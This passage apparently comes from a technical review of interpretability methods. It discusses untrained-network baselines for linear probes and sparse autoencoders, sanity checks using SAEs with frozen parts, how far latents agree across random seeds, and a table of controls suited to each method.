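Probes on the trained model had an average R² of 0.88, compared with 0.33 for the untrained copy. The untrained copy's score doubled to 0.66 when the penalty on the probe's weights was chosen by cross-validation. A poorly tuned control can therefore make training seem to add more than it did. Reverse predictivity was 0.18 for the trained model and 0.02 for the untrained one. In the underwater scenes, the trained model reached 35% of its ceiling and the untrained copy 5%.

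Transfer between styles also gave evidence that training had added structure. For another summary of the model's activations, the correlation between predicted and true positions was 0.91 within a style and 0.65 across styles. For the untrained copy, the correlations were 0.51 and 0.23, and the probes for the animals' positions did not transfer at all. Five other vision transformers also had higher reverse predictivity than their untrained copies.

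The result was less clear on other images. On two standard sets of artificial pictures, training improved decoding but lowered reverse predictivity. The untrained networks' activity varied along only a few dimensions on these pictures, so a few properties could more easily explain a large share of it. On photographs of faces, trained models reached 28–36% of their ceilings and untrained models reached 7–11%.

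These measurements mainly test whether the chosen properties dominate the activity, which is a stricter requirement than being represented. A general-purpose model has to represent much else besides the positions of six figures. Among three DINOv3 models, positions could be decoded best from the largest, yet they accounted for the smallest share of its variance. Kutluozen and colleagues accept that a pretrained model shouldn't be expected to be a linear world model, and note that their measurements can undervalue rare or weak features and properties encoded along a curve. Low reverse predictivity is therefore a reason not to treat a probe's direction as one of the network's main axes, but it isn't evidence that the probe found structure that doesn't exist.

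### Autoencoders with little to learn

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with random weights. In many settings, language models could describe the resulting latents about as accurately as they could describe latents from trained models, and the SAEs reconstructed the activations about as well.

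One reply is that a random transformer still receives structured input. Each word starts with its own vector, and random layers can transform that vector while keeping the word recognisable. A latent that responds only to "Tuesday" is then easy to describe correctly, even though the network has learned nothing about days. The latent reflects real structure in the text, and the error is to present it as a concept the model learned or uses. Average description scores cannot rule out this error, so Heap and colleagues recommend untrained baselines and measures of how abstract the latents are.

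*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* keeps the trained network and restricts the SAE. The researchers trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma-2-2B, using 500 million tokens, and compared them with three restricted versions:

- With a frozen decoder, every latent keeps a random direction, but the SAE can learn when to activate it.
- With a frozen encoder, the weights that determine when a latent responds stay random, but the SAE can learn the thresholds and the decoder directions.
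- With a softly frozen decoder, the directions can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

| Test | Fully trained SAEs | Restricted SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Classification with a few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Targeted editing of the model's answers | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These small differences show that learning freely barely improves an SAE's scores on these tests. They don't show that fully trained latents are meaningless, since every restricted version still learns something. Even the soft restriction's cosine limit of 0.8 lets a latent turn by about 37 degrees. A latent that starts perpendicular to a feature can therefore reach a cosine of 0.6 with it, compared with about 0.02 for two typical random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space.

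Synthetic data give more direct evidence of latents without matching features. When Korznikov and colleagues let their 3,200 synthetic features vary widely in frequency, as features probably do in language, the SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. Three of the four designs recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all belonging to the most frequent features. Unless many latents in these SAEs were near-copies of one another, most matched no single true feature closely. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 43%.

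### Different latents from different random seeds

A number called the seed determines the random weights an SAE starts training with. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared the latents of SAEs trained on the same activations with different seeds. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents on a layer of Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the latents were shared between seeds. The latents from one training run are therefore not a complete list of a model's features.

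The latents that differ between runs may still all be real. If a layer has many more features than the SAE has latents, each run can find a different selection. For example, if all features were equally easy to learn and each run found 131,000 of them at random, an overlap of 30% would imply about 440,000 features. Different runs could also split a general concept into different but equally valid specific ones.

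A less favourable explanation is that latents from different seeds may differ because each has moved only a short way from its random starting point. In the restricted SAEs, reconstruction error fell early in training while decoder directions stayed close to where they began.

The amount of overlap is not enough to tell which of these explanations is right. If the unshared latents are real, more of them should reappear in larger SAEs or across many runs, and they should affect the network's output in the ways their descriptions imply. Agreement between seeds doesn't prove that a latent is real either, because the same training objective can produce the same error every time, as with feature absorption, which lowers the loss whatever the seed.

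### Controls for each method

Each method needs a comparison that removes the structure of interest but keeps whatever else could produce the same result.

| Method | Comparison | Result that supports the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Regression or TDR with a slowly changing variable | The same neurons with the variable taken from other sessions, or from newly generated sequences if the experimenter sets it at random | Activity follows the variable from its own session more closely |
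| PCA and other unsupervised factorizations | Artificial signals with the same smoothness and differences in timing | The component or rotation is absent from the artificial signals or much weaker there |
| Linear probe | Random labels that stay fixed for each word, and an untrained copy of the network with an equally well-tuned probe | Accuracy is clearly higher than in both comparisons |
| Sparse autoencoder | An untrained copy of the network, SAEs with frozen parts, and several seeds | Scores exceed both baselines, and the latent recurs across seeds or has the effect its description predicts |
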